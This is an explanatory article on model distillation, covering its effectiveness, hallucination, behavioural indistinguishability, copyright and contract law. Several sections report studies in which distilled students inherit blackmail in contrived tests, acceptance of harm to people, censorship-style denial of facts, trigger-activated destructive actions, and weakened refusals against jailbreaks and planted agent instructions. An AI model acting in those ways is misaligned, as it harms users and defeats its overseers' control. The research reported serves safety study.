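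Reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, so the researchers trained the student by imitation on the same amount of data, about 138,000 answers. About 98,000 of these were wrong but may still have contained useful steps. With this much data, imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning on the other tests. It did even better when 90% of the answers came from a version of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning and 10% came from Qwen3-14B. An outsider would have to do the reinforcement learning first to get that mix, so it isn't much of a shortcut.

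The range of methods the student sees may be part of the explanation. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that imitation strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrates, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works. Hou and colleagues found 138 solution methods in their data, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and students trained on those datasets used rare methods more often to solve other kinds of problem.

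### Training on facts the student doesn't know

Imitation might also train a student model to make up facts. Suppose the teacher can name the founder of a small museum and the student can't. Fine-tuning penalises the student until it gives the founder's name. The student can memorise that name, but it can also reduce the penalty by producing a plausible name whenever a question looks like this one. Gudibande and colleagues credit this argument to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and others, and add that it may be a reason not to imitate a model with more knowledge than the student.

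Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of unfamiliar facts with Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question many times before training, and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

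$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the number of training examples, and the two N's are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned all the known ones and a tenth of the unknown ones should score about 40.1%. If training continues until it has learned every example, the predicted score falls to 36.4%.

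The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping training early avoided nearly all the harm. After the full 50 passes through only unknown facts, the model correctly answered just 56% of the questions it had previously always got right, compared with 98% after 50 passes through facts it knew well.

These results show harm, but not that the model had learned to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) came closer to showing that in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, arranging the data so that the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C, so it had learned what answers to unfamiliar questions tended to look like.

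They also found a remedy, which was to replace the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know". The model then learned to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" answers at random didn't work, because the model then gave that answer just as often to familiar questions. A developer copying a closed model could do this with little extra work by testing the student model before training and changing the examples it couldn't answer.

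Guessing doesn't explain why models forget facts they used to know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts about which country a place is in. Some of the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with realistic names and by no more than 4 with codes. A habit of guessing should have done similar harm in both cases. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece seems to disturb what the model has stored about similar names, such as Milan.

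Both explanations can be right, because Kang and colleagues studied questions the model could never answer, while Kaplan and colleagues studied questions it had answered correctly before.

The damage looks moderate for actual distillation data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples. Its accuracy on facts it had known fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below where it started. Adding a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the student, similar to the one in RLHF, limited the fall to 1.7 points without making the answers less helpful.

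Unfamiliar facts do most of their harm in late passes through the training data, but Ren and colleagues found that students need many passes through reasoning traces. A developer whose dataset contains both may have to filter out the unfamiliar facts before training.

### Telling the copy from the original

Test scores show whether a student gets the right answers, but someone copying an assistant may also want it to behave like the original. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, borrows a way of measuring this from cryptography. A referee secretly chooses the teacher or the student. A tester sends it up to q prompts, reads the answers and guesses which model wrote them, using no more than a set amount of computation, t. The tester's advantage is

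$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A tester trying to tell the student from the teacher has an advantage of 0 if they do no better than chance and 0.5 if they are always right. The student counts as indistinguishable from the teacher, within a margin ε, if no tester of a specified type has an advantage above ε on a specified range of prompts.

Hasan wrote 5,000 prompts of ten kinds, including coding, summaries, ambiguous requests and conflicting instructions. Qwen and Llama teachers with 3 billion weights answered them, and smaller students from the same families trained on 4,000 of the answers. On the other 1,000 prompts, the average similarity in meaning between the Qwen student's answers and its teacher's rose from 0.79 to 0.86.

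The Llama teacher then served as a judge, comparing the Qwen teacher's and student's answers side by side to identify the teacher's. Hasan ran each comparison in both orders and kept only the consistent verdicts. The judge was right 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% after, so its advantage over chance fell from 0.158 to 0.081. After distillation, it was most accurate on prompts about formatting, prompts with typos or noisy instructions, and technical questions.

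Even an advantage of 0.081 adds up over many prompts. If the verdicts were independent, the majority of 101 consistent ones would correctly identify the teacher about 95% of the time. Getting that many would take about 190 prompts, since the judge was consistent on only 53% of them. The judge was a small model, and a stronger one might need far fewer prompts, so 0.081 is a minimum for how different the two models are.

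Being hard to tell apart from its teacher also doesn't make a student accurate. A judge that can't check the facts in an answer has to rely on other clues, as the crowd workers in the False Promise experiments did. The researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, but this also removed some of the prompts most likely to expose a weak student.

Using a stronger model as the judge didn't solve the problem. GPT-4 chose ChatGPT's answers slightly more often than people did, but its ratings followed the same trends. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) tests AI judges by having a model rewrite answers, for instance to make them as short as possible, while leaving the meaning and any errors unchanged. A judge that scored only accuracy would give both versions the same score, but the paper concludes that AI judges often give more weight to style. Questions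 with checkable answers, or raters who know the subject, are a much safer way to compare a copy with its teacher.

### Less variety and inherited habits

Assistants give less varied answers than base models, and a student trained on an assistant's answers is likely to give less varied answers too. Lake and colleagues measured the effect of post-training by sampling five answers to each question. On average, two answers from the base Llama 2 had 11% of their word stems in common, while two from Llama 2 Chat had 34%.

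The content that Chat dropped from the base model's answers was usually unhelpful. On controversial questions, the base model's answers tended to support either yes or no, while Chat's more often presented both sides. This narrower range of answers probably suits someone who asks a question once, but it is less useful for someone who wants a hundred different story ideas or plans to train another model on the answers.

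If many developers learn from the same few teachers, their models may also become more alike. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) proposes scoring how similar two agents' wording and response templates are, and treats a close match as a sign of distillation. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student of DeepSeek-R1 used logical connectors, and words that make its reasoning sound human, about as often as R1 did.

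Some habits a student inherits make it worse. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared students of a later version of R1 with students of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The R1 students fitted their training data better but did worse on reasoning tests, so a developer who looked only at training loss would have chosen the wrong teacher. R1's traces often branched off into new approaches, and the students seem to have copied this. Removing the traces with the most branching raised scores by an average of 3.6 points across five benchmarks.

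### Can a student surpass its teacher?

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the teacher's ability is roughly the upper limit for a copy. For pure imitation, this follows from the training loss, which is lowest when the copy's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. A copy that improves on a wrong answer from the teacher therefore has a higher loss.

Filtering out the teacher's wrong answers changes what the student imitates. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on a typical attempt, but its most common answer over 64 attempts was right for 86.7% of the problems, and at least one attempt was right for 90%. If R1 solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and the developer keeps only those, the student trains only on correct solutions and may become more reliable than R1 on similar problems. Filtering fails on problems the teacher never solves, because there are no correct attempts to keep.

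A student can also keep improving after imitation by practising on problems with checkable answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several models that other developers made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's students. In one case, the 32-billion-weight student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 72.6% to 79.7%, level with R1, which has about twenty times as many weights. In another, the 7-billion-weight student's score rose from 55.5% to 69.8%. Matching R1 on one competition doesn't make a student its equal in general.

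Surpassing the teacher is harder at tasks such as legal advice or essay writing, because no program can check the answers. The developer has to pay people to judge them or have a model do it. If that model is the teacher, the student will learn to give answers the teacher rates highly, including any it rates highly by mistake.

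## Do refusals, values and quirks carry over to the copy?

The students trained by Gudibande and colleagues picked up some of ChatGPT's caution, along with its lists and authoritative tone. The researchers tested them on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model into offensive text, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity detector. Students trained on more of ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic output, because they had learned to decline much as ChatGPT does.

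In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic predicts that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. It offers no test of such a model.

Both claims can be true. The 2023 student models started as text predictors that had never learned to refuse, and they trained on a broad mix of conversations, evidently including some in which ChatGPT declined. A developer who collects only answers about programming will get very few refusals, and the standard method discards those. A model can also avoid offensive language and still give dangerous help, such as explaining a cyberattack. Closed services also run some safeguards outside the model, and a student can't learn those from the model's answers.

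### The medical-model study

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) tested a student model trained only on harmless data. They sent 48,000 ordinary medical questions to Meditron-7B, a small medical model, and trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the answers. They then gave Meditron, the trained Llama and the original Llama 50 harmful medical requests in ten categories, such as self-harm and drug misuse. A separate model, Llama Guard, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They also counted how often each model gave a substantive answer instead of declining, and repeated the safety test with 5,000 model-written requests.

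| Model | Substantive answers (50 requests) | Unsafe answers (50 requests) | Unsafe answers (5,000 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron, the teacher | 14% | 66% | 49% |
| Llama 3 before distillation | 78% | 46% | 48% |
| Llama 3 after distillation | 94% | 86% | 65% |

The student was less safe than its teacher, and less safe than it had been before training on the teacher's answers. The gap is smaller on the 5,000 requests than on the 50, but the larger sample is better evidence.

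The teacher, Meditron, declined 86% of the 50 requests, yet 66% of its answers were rated unsafe, so at least half of its answers must have counted as both refusals and unsafe answers. At least one of the two measures is probably unreliable.

Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill carried over while safety did not, but their evidence for the first claim is weak and much less clear than their evidence for the second. They measured how similar the models' answers to harmless questions were to the teacher's, not how many were correct. The student's answers were less similar to the teacher's than the original Llama's were on one measure of meaning (0.42 against 0.50) and slightly more similar on another (0.35 against 0.32).

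### How harmless training weakens refusals

A student can lose refusals it already had, as well as fail to learn its teacher's. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found such losses in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small assistants that already refused most harmful requests and trained them on about 15,000 harmless instructions, using both the dataset's reference answers and a larger teacher's probabilities. For comparison, they also trained the assistants on the reference answers alone.

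This table shows how often each student went along with harmful requests, on whichever of four tests its score rose most after distillation:

| Student and test | Before training | Reference answers only | With a teacher | With a teacher, no conversation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12% | 23% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16% | 53% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 18% | 32% | 31% | 18% |

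On the other tests, distillation raised the rate by about 8 points or less. For Gemma and Qwen, training on the reference answers alone did as much damage as distilling from the teacher, so most of the harm came from further training on text in which the assistant always complies. Only Llama did much worse with a teacher than with the reference answers alone.

The last column shows students trained without the special markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. They kept more of their refusals, perhaps because they were trained to comply in a format that users' requests don't have. But they also improved less at following ordinary instructions.

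Distillation can strengthen refusals when the developer sets out to teach them. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a small teacher whose developers had rewritten or replaced unsafe documents in its original training text. Students learned from it by on-policy distillation on safety prompts. Later fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the success rate of harmful requests by 5 points in one such student, and by nearly 12 in a student with only ordinary safety training. This method needs the teacher's probabilities, but someone copying a closed model can still send it requests it ought to refuse and keep the refusals in the training data.

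### Government tests of suspected copies

Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of training on Claude's answers. The US standards agency NIST found that R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's refusals). The American models NIST tested complied with 8%. When acting as an agent, DeepSeek's model was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in its task. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the American models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models.

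CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, later examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models used for comparison, so the comparison is weak evidence of whose safeguards are better.

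The models were easy to misuse, but these results can't show whether distillation was the cause. DeepSeek may simply have spent less on safety training than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Anthropic also doesn't say which DeepSeek models, if any, were trained on the answers it describes. A proper test would compare two versions of the same base model that differ only in whether they were trained on Claude's answers, and only the developer could easily make them.

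### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits from text that has nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher to love an animal, such as cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
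2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A student with the same original weights trains on 10,000 of these lists, without seeing the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded questions and 100 answers to each.

In one version, a Qwen model named the wolf in 9% of answers before training and 50% afterwards.

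A short calculation helps to explain why the two models usually need the same starting weights. Suppose those weights are θ, and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where the small change δ gives it the trait. The change also shifts the teacher's outputs on number lists by about Jδ, where J is a matrix showing how much each output responds to each weight. If the student starts at θ and trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

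$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

where η is the size of the step. The overlap can't be negative, so the student's weights move towards the teacher's or stay level with them, even though the lists never mention animals. In a student with different starting weights, other combinations of weights control numbers and animals, so copying the numbers needn't bring the preference with it.

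The calculation applies only to small changes in weights and doesn't guarantee a noticeable shift. Nief and colleagues' teacher got its preference from an instruction, which seems to have an effect similar to a small change in weights. In practice the effect is fragile. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The effect was strongest with matrices of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. When the researchers removed Qwen's usual system prompt for the test, the wolf's share fell from 50% to 13%. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

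Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect can occur when a student sees only the teacher's text, so hiding the teacher's output probabilities doesn't prevent it. However, an outsider's student almost never shares a closed model's starting weights, so subliminal learning in this strict sense is mainly a risk for companies that distil their own models.

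### Traits that pass between model families

A trait can pass to an unrelated model through more ordinary training data. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people and the other to avoid it. These two versions and the original then answered thousands of science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to questions that every version could solve, and trained student models from three families on those answers.

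They tested the students with ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation chooses between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often two of the students avoided the harm:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| IBM's Granite 4.1 8B | 28% | 45% | 52% |

The third student, from Mistral, showed the same order. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral teachers, the effect was weaker, and with Granite it nearly disappeared.

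The two teachers would have chosen a different next token at only about 2% of positions, often in ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those tokens out of the training loss cut the gap between Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between Qwen students from 28 to 20. Rewording all the answers with another model didn't remove the gap. Standard tests of refusal showed no consistent difference between the students, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the change.

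*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports inherited traits in Google's own models. The team took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been through post-training and trained it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data, with answers from different teachers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both habits largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because the two Gemini models had different starting weights.

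The team then tried to remove the traits by changing the data. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts hardly reduced the doubts about the year, but keeping them and replacing their answers with Olmo's removed the doubts. Likewise, deleting the 5% of prompts that involved role-play hardly reduced blackmail, but replacing their answers removed it. This may be because a student with no examples of a situation falls back on related habits from the rest of the data, whereas a replacement answer teaches it a different response.

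Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, got similar results with open models from different companies. The clearest case is political censorship. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B denied about 44% of documented facts. Conmy trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the four that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. Llama's rate of denial rose from about 1% to 35%. Adding 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest model, Google's Gemma 3, lowered the rate to about 5%.

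Blackmail carried over less reliably. Training on Gemma 4's answers raised the rate in NVIDIA's Nemotron from 5% to 26%, but a Qwen base model trained on the same answers almost never blackmailed. As before, deleting the role-play prompts made no difference to Nemotron's rate, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with Qwen's cut it to 9%.

A trait that appears only under certain conditions may be harder to pass on. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), one teacher learned to take destructive actions mainly when given a trigger phrase, and none of its students picked up the behaviour. But the teacher had learned it only partially, so a stronger version might have carried over.

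### Students that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

Some models identify themselves as another company's assistant. The simplest explanation is that they were trained on answers in which the teacher names itself. In one of Conmy's experiments, a Qwen student trained on Gemma 3's answers identified itself as Gemma. It stopped doing so after Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or a few related names. The student had also picked up Gemma's tendency to write despairing replies when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, and this tendency remained just as strong after the removal. Identifying as Gemma therefore can't explain the tendency.

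A model can also learn the wrong name without anyone querying the other company's service. For broad imitation, for example, Gudibande and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations that were already on the web. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that text gathered from the web contains more and more model output. A model trained on that text may give the name it has seen most often after questions like "Who are you?", unless its developer has taught it another.

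A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of deliberate copying. Suppose 30% of deliberate copies and 20% of other models gave a wrong name. If a model was equally likely to be either, a wrong name would raise the probability of deliberate copying only from 50% to 60%. A correct name is also weak evidence against deliberate copying, because a developer can remove the teacher's name with a simple word filter.

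### Testing and retraining a copy

Anyone who needs a safe copy should test it as a new model, using more than direct harmful requests. In the safety group FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, but its safeguards failed almost every time under deliberate attack. Testing should also cover how the copy weighs harm against its goals, whether planted instructions can hijack it when it acts as an agent, whether it flatters users, and what it says about politically sensitive subjects.

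The most useful comparisons are with the same student before distillation and with another copy of it trained on a different teacher's answers to the same prompts. One run of each isn't enough. In the agent study, one student's score for the unsafe trait rose from 9% to 28% after a single record out of 1,200 was removed. The study interprets this as a sign of how much results vary between runs.

Some safety training can make a copy less safe. Tang and Yen tried two methods on their students, using prompts from the same public safety dataset. Supervised fine-tuning raised the Qwen students' compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 60%, and they almost stopped avoiding harm in ManagerBench. Training on preference pairs with DPO cut compliance to 7% or less and made the students avoid harm more often. However, the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm only 39% of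 the time, compared with 52% for the student of the original teacher.

When Tang and Yen instead used preference pairs about choosing between achieving a goal and avoiding harm, those choices improved but refusals did not. A developer therefore can't assume that training one kind of safe behaviour will repair another.

Tests like these can find only the traits a developer thinks to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for identifying a subliminally transferred trait without knowing in advance what it is. The method is designed for students that share their teacher's starting weights, so it may not work on a copy of a closed model. For such a copy, a more practical precaution is to replace some of the teacher's answers with another model's, especially on subjects where the teacher is known to behave badly.

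## Is it permitted to train on another company's model?

Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, is not itself illegal (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, a Reuters report on AsiaOne, 2026). But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all require customers to accept terms that forbid using their services to build competing models. No court appears to have ruled on these terms, so it is uncertain how far one would enforce them.

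### What the contracts forbid

| Terms | What they forbid | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for individuals | Using output to develop competing models | None |
| OpenAI, for businesses | Using output to develop competing models | Classifiers and similar tools kept in-house; tuning OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic, for businesses | Using the service to build a competing product, including a competing model | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
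| Google, general terms | Using AI-generated content to develop any machine-learning model | None |
| Google, Gemini API | Using the service to develop competing models | None |

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals, also forbid automatic extraction of output, so using a script to collect answers from the ChatGPT website breaks the terms, whatever the answers are for. The business row describes the agreement OpenAI issued in May 2025. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. AsiaOne reported in November that OpenAI still restricted competing models, with exceptions.

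Small differences in wording could decide a case. OpenAI restricts what customers do with the output, while Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* restrict the purpose for which they use the service. If a company asked Claude for tax advice all year and then decided to train a rival model on the saved answers, it could argue that it never used Claude "to build" anything. Anthropic's clause is broader in another respect, because it covers any competing product. A company that had Claude write the software for a rival chatbot would seem to break the clause even if it didn't train on any of Claude's answers.

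Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines "compete" in its contract. The bookkeeping company in the earlier cost example wants an assistant for bookkeepers, and ChatGPT also answers bookkeeping questions. OpenAI could call that competition, while the company could reply that it sells accounting help, not a general assistant. The restriction on competing covers more businesses as OpenAI adds products.

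Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to use Claude's outputs to train tools for sentiment analysis, categorising content, summarising, extracting information and searching, provided these don't compete with Anthropic's models. It doesn't allow them to train general chatbots or models for open-ended writing, which probably rules out the bookkeeping assistant. The article also prohibits using outputs "as training targets for models". Read literally, this would forbid even the permitted classifiers, because when a classifier is trained on Claude's labels, those labels are its training targets. Anthropic presumably means competing models, but a cautious customer would ask for written permission.

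Google's general and developer terms set different limits on training. The general Terms of Service that took effect in July ban using Google's AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models of any kind (Google, 2026). The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, for developers, ban only developing competing models. That restriction was still in the version dated March 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. Where the two sets of terms conflict, the service-specific terms take precedence. But a customer can obey both by not training any models, so Google could argue that they don't conflict.

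### What a company can do about a breach

The simplest remedy is to close the customer's account. Anthropic can suspend a customer once it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the ban, and OpenAI can suspend a customer that has violated its agreement. Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration but can still ask a court to order a customer to stop.

Anthropic would find it harder to recover damages. Its contract excludes lost profits and caps damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The bookkeeping company would have paid $8,160 for its prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5.2. If it had bought nothing else, it would owe at most that amount for breaking the contract.

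OpenAI is better protected. Under the May 2025 agreement, it can claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the restrictions. A similar 12-month cap applies, but not to wilful misconduct, which may well include deliberate copying.

Anthropic might recover more than its own liability cap allows if the customer did more than breach the contract. California law governs its contracts with customers outside Europe. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), a food company accused its manufacturer of trying to clone its barbecue sauce and supply the supermarket directly. The state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for a pure breach of contract. A customer who lied about its identity, and so may have committed fraud, therefore risks higher damages than one who signed up under its real name.

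A customer who breaches the terms can also lose legal protection. Anthropic promises to defend customers if someone sues them over Claude's outputs, for instance because an answer copied a book. The promise covers only use that complies with those terms.

### Whom the terms bind

People who download chats that strangers have posted online have usually promised the model's developer nothing. In the blog post *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, the open-model developer Hartford argues that users can publish their output under an open licence because OpenAI gives them ownership of it, and that the ban doesn't bind the next person who uses the data. This is a developer's interpretation, not a ruling, but it agrees with the ordinary principle that contracts bind only the parties.

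Even if the downloader also has an OpenAI account, a ban on using "Output" doesn't seem to cover other people's published chats. OpenAI defines output as what the service returns for the customer's own input, and adds that responses generated for other users are not the customer's output.

Google's general terms leave less room for that argument. They cover AI-generated content from its services without specifying who requested it, and Google says they bind anyone who uses those services, signed in or not. On that reading, a researcher who uses Google Search and trains on a stranger's Gemini chats has broken the terms. A court might well refuse to hold the researcher to them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit declined to hold an online shopper to terms that the shop had only linked to on its pages, because nothing showed that the shopper knew about them.

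In California, a company can sue a developer that never agreed to its terms if the developer knows about them and deliberately induces a customer to breach them. A developer that pays account holders to collect answers is therefore in a much weaker position than one that finds the answers on the web. The account holders would also be at fault, because Anthropic's customers promise not to support anyone else's attempt to build a competing model.

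### Licences for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models are usually more generous.

| Model | Training another model on its outputs |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Allowed; DeepSeek's release expressly mentions distillation |
| Qwen 3 and gpt-oss | Allowed under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Allowed, but a student that is distributed must have a name beginning with "Llama" |
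| Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 | Forbidden, except to improve Llama models |
| Gemma 3 | Allowed, but a student trained to perform like Gemma inherits Google's restrictions on use |

Meta changed its rule in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. Google treats a model trained to imitate Gemma 3 as a version of Gemma, even if that model has none of Gemma's weights and learned only from text Gemma generated.

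It is unclear how far these conditions bind someone who never accepted them. A software licence normally works because copying the software without permission would infringe copyright. Weights are numbers that a training algorithm produced, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects them.

### Copyright in a model's answers

If a developer owned copyright in its model's answers, it could sue people who had never agreed to its terms. In the United States, developers mostly can't claim this copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Stephen Thaler had tried to register copyright in a picture with a machine as its only author, and the federal appeals court in Washington held that the law requires a human author. The court did not decide how much a person has to contribute when making something with AI.

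The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that prompts alone, with the technology then available, don't give a user enough control over the result to make the user its author. People can still own whatever they wrote themselves, and a creative selection or arrangement of generated material. A carefully chosen collection of answers might therefore have some protection, but that protection would belong to whoever chose them and wouldn't cover the individual answers.

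OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they might have in outputs to the customer. Anthropic does so only if the customer follows its terms, so a customer who trains a rival model might never receive those rights. This helps Anthropic only if it had a copyright in the outputs to begin with.

Copyright matters more when an answer repeats something a person wrote. Barbero and colleagues found that open models can reproduce their post-training examples, and a developer may own the examples its contractors wrote. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025) suggests how a court might treat a rival that trained on those examples. Ross used summaries of legal points written by editors of the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. A federal judge in Delaware rejected its fair use defence, largely because it meant to compete with Westlaw, and Ross appealed. A model developer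 who sued on the same grounds would have to identify the copied examples in court, disclosing some of its secret data.

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that critics commonly responded to Anthropic's complaints about distillation by pointing out that AI companies defend their own training on other people's work as fair use. The charge of hypocrisy has some force morally, but it is a poor legal defence. Fair use excuses copying that would otherwise infringe copyright. A customer who breaks a contract with an AI company is still liable for the breach, whereas most authors whose books were used for training had no contract with the company.

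### Does copyright law override the contract?

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley make the best-known case against these terms in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They argue that weights and outputs mostly lack copyright, so there may be nothing for a developer to license. A developer could still claim breach of contract under state law, but federal copyright law may displace that claim.

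The Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. A court considers whether the material is of a kind copyright law deals with, such as writing, and whether the claim protects only rights the Act already covers, such as the right to make copies. The Act can override a claim even when copyright doesn't protect the material. Otherwise, a state could give a publisher exclusive rights over text that Congress had deliberately left free.

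Courts disagree about whether a company can use a contract to stop others from copying material whose copyright it doesn't own. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online for profit, in breach of the licence. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a claim that Google had taken song lyrics from the Genius website against its terms. In *X v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against a company that collected public posts. The judge reasoned that enforcing X's terms would give X something like a private copyright in posts that belonged to its users.

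Henderson and Lemley think courts would be even less likely to enforce bans on competing than bans on harmful uses, because bans on competing restrict competition as well as creating something close to a new property right. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable. They admit that this would leave developers with fewer ways to stop genuine misuse.

The best reply is that buying answers is unlike scraping a website. X's posts were already public, whereas a closed model's answer exists only because a customer requested it and the developer paid to compute it. The developer sells this service on stated conditions, and the one at issue restricts how answers are used more than whether they are copied. A customer may print an answer in a million brochures but may not train a competing model on it, and copyright would never impose a restriction in that form.

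This reply seems convincing against a company that opened an account to copy the model, but it is much less convincing against someone who found the model's answers on the web, because the developer would then be claiming a right that binds everyone.

### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner also has to show misappropriation, which usually means that someone got the information by "improper means", such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. The Act's definition of improper means expressly excludes reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it.

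A model developer has difficulty identifying what the secret was. It sells its model's answers to almost anyone, and both Anthropic and OpenAI class inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information. The preference data and the reward model are much better candidates for a secret, but an outsider can't recover either from ordinary answers. A student model may therefore behave like its teacher without the student's developer having learned a secret.

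The most useful precedent for developers is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). Compulife let the public request life-insurance quotes on its website, and its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. The Eleventh Circuit held that the whole database could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, and that collecting so many by machine could be improper. In 2024 the court upheld a finding against the competitors.

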